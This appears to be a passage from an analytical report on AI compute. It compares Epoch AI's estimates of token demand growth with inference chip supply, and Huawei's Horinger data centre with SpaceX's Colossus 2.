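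Token counts from Google and from all providers have been growing about tenfold per year, while Epoch expected supply to grow 3.4-fold. Epoch concluded that a shortage of computing capacity was probably near, especially for long agentic requests. It also concluded that prices for the largest models would rise while everyday users moved to smaller ones.

The growth rates support the direction of that conclusion, but not a precise date. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year. If demand started at 4 billion tokens per second and supply at 6 billion, demand would overtake supply in less than five months. If they started at 200 million and 20 billion, it would take more than four years. If they started at 4 billion and 500 million, demand would already be eight times supply.

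Using Li's 4.6-fold growth for supply would lengthen the first case to about six months and the second to almost six years. The substitution is rough because Li's figure covers a single year and a different set of chips. Supply would still grow more slowly than demand.

#### Where the comparison is weakest

The lowest supply estimate, 500 million tokens per second, is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single turn, so the chips had to process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. Agents reuse most of their input across turns, as in AgentX's coding sessions, so they require much less input processing.

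The calculation also leaves out chips that provide about 60 percent of the world's AI arithmetic speed. If these were all H100s, with a tenth of the GB300's inference capacity per unit of arithmetic speed, including them would raise supply by only about 15 percent. If they matched the GB300 on this ratio, supply would rise by 150 percent. However, the calculation assumes that every GB200 and GB300 is available for inference, which overstates supply.

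On the demand side, many of the tokens come from small models, which need far less hardware than Kimi K2.6. Tenfold growth in tokens therefore does not mean tenfold growth in the work chips must do. Epoch also points out that more efficient models need less hardware for existing uses but can increase demand by making new uses affordable.

### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

On 6 November 2026, three days before the index appeared, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2.

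Epoch estimates the capacity of the Horinger site from satellite images, the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. The images show, for example, when cooling fans start turning. It estimates that the site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August.

Restating the comparison for inference would require one more factor:

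inference ratio = 7 percent × (Horinger's inference capacity per unit of arithmetic ÷ Colossus 2's)

To calculate that factor, Epoch would need to know how many chips of each type both sites have, and each type's memory capacity, memory bandwidth and linked group size. Epoch believes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, but the number of chips there depends on the mix. Reaching 81,000 H100-equivalents would take about 105,000 chips if all were 910Cs, or about 230,000 if all were 910Bs. Epoch would also need index scores for both Huawei chips and for the chips at Colossus 2.

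Horinger's share would fall to 0.7 percent if Colossus 2 contained only GB300s in racks and Huawei's chips had the same inference capacity per unit of arithmetic speed as the H100. The share could also rise, because Huawei's chips have a lot of memory for their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has nearly three times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei in 2026. If that ratio applied to these two sites, Horinger would have about 20 percent of Colossus 2's memory, but its share of inference capacity would also depend on bandwidth, links and software.

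The choice of unit will also affect estimates of Horinger's growth. Epoch AI projects 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026 and 141,000 in February 2028, when a building with about 76,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips should open. The projected increase works out to about 0.49 H100-equivalents per chip, so the 950DT appears slower at arithmetic than the older 910C, which Epoch rates at 0.77. An inference score could rank the two chips differently if the 950DT has better memory or links.

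The same problem affects national totals. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China's chips include Nvidia's H20. The January 2026 sales table lists about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. But in the earlier calculation for groups of eight chips that reuse 95 percent of their input, an H20 did 0.9 times the work of an H100. For that work, the same H20s would match about 1.3 million H100s, six times as many.
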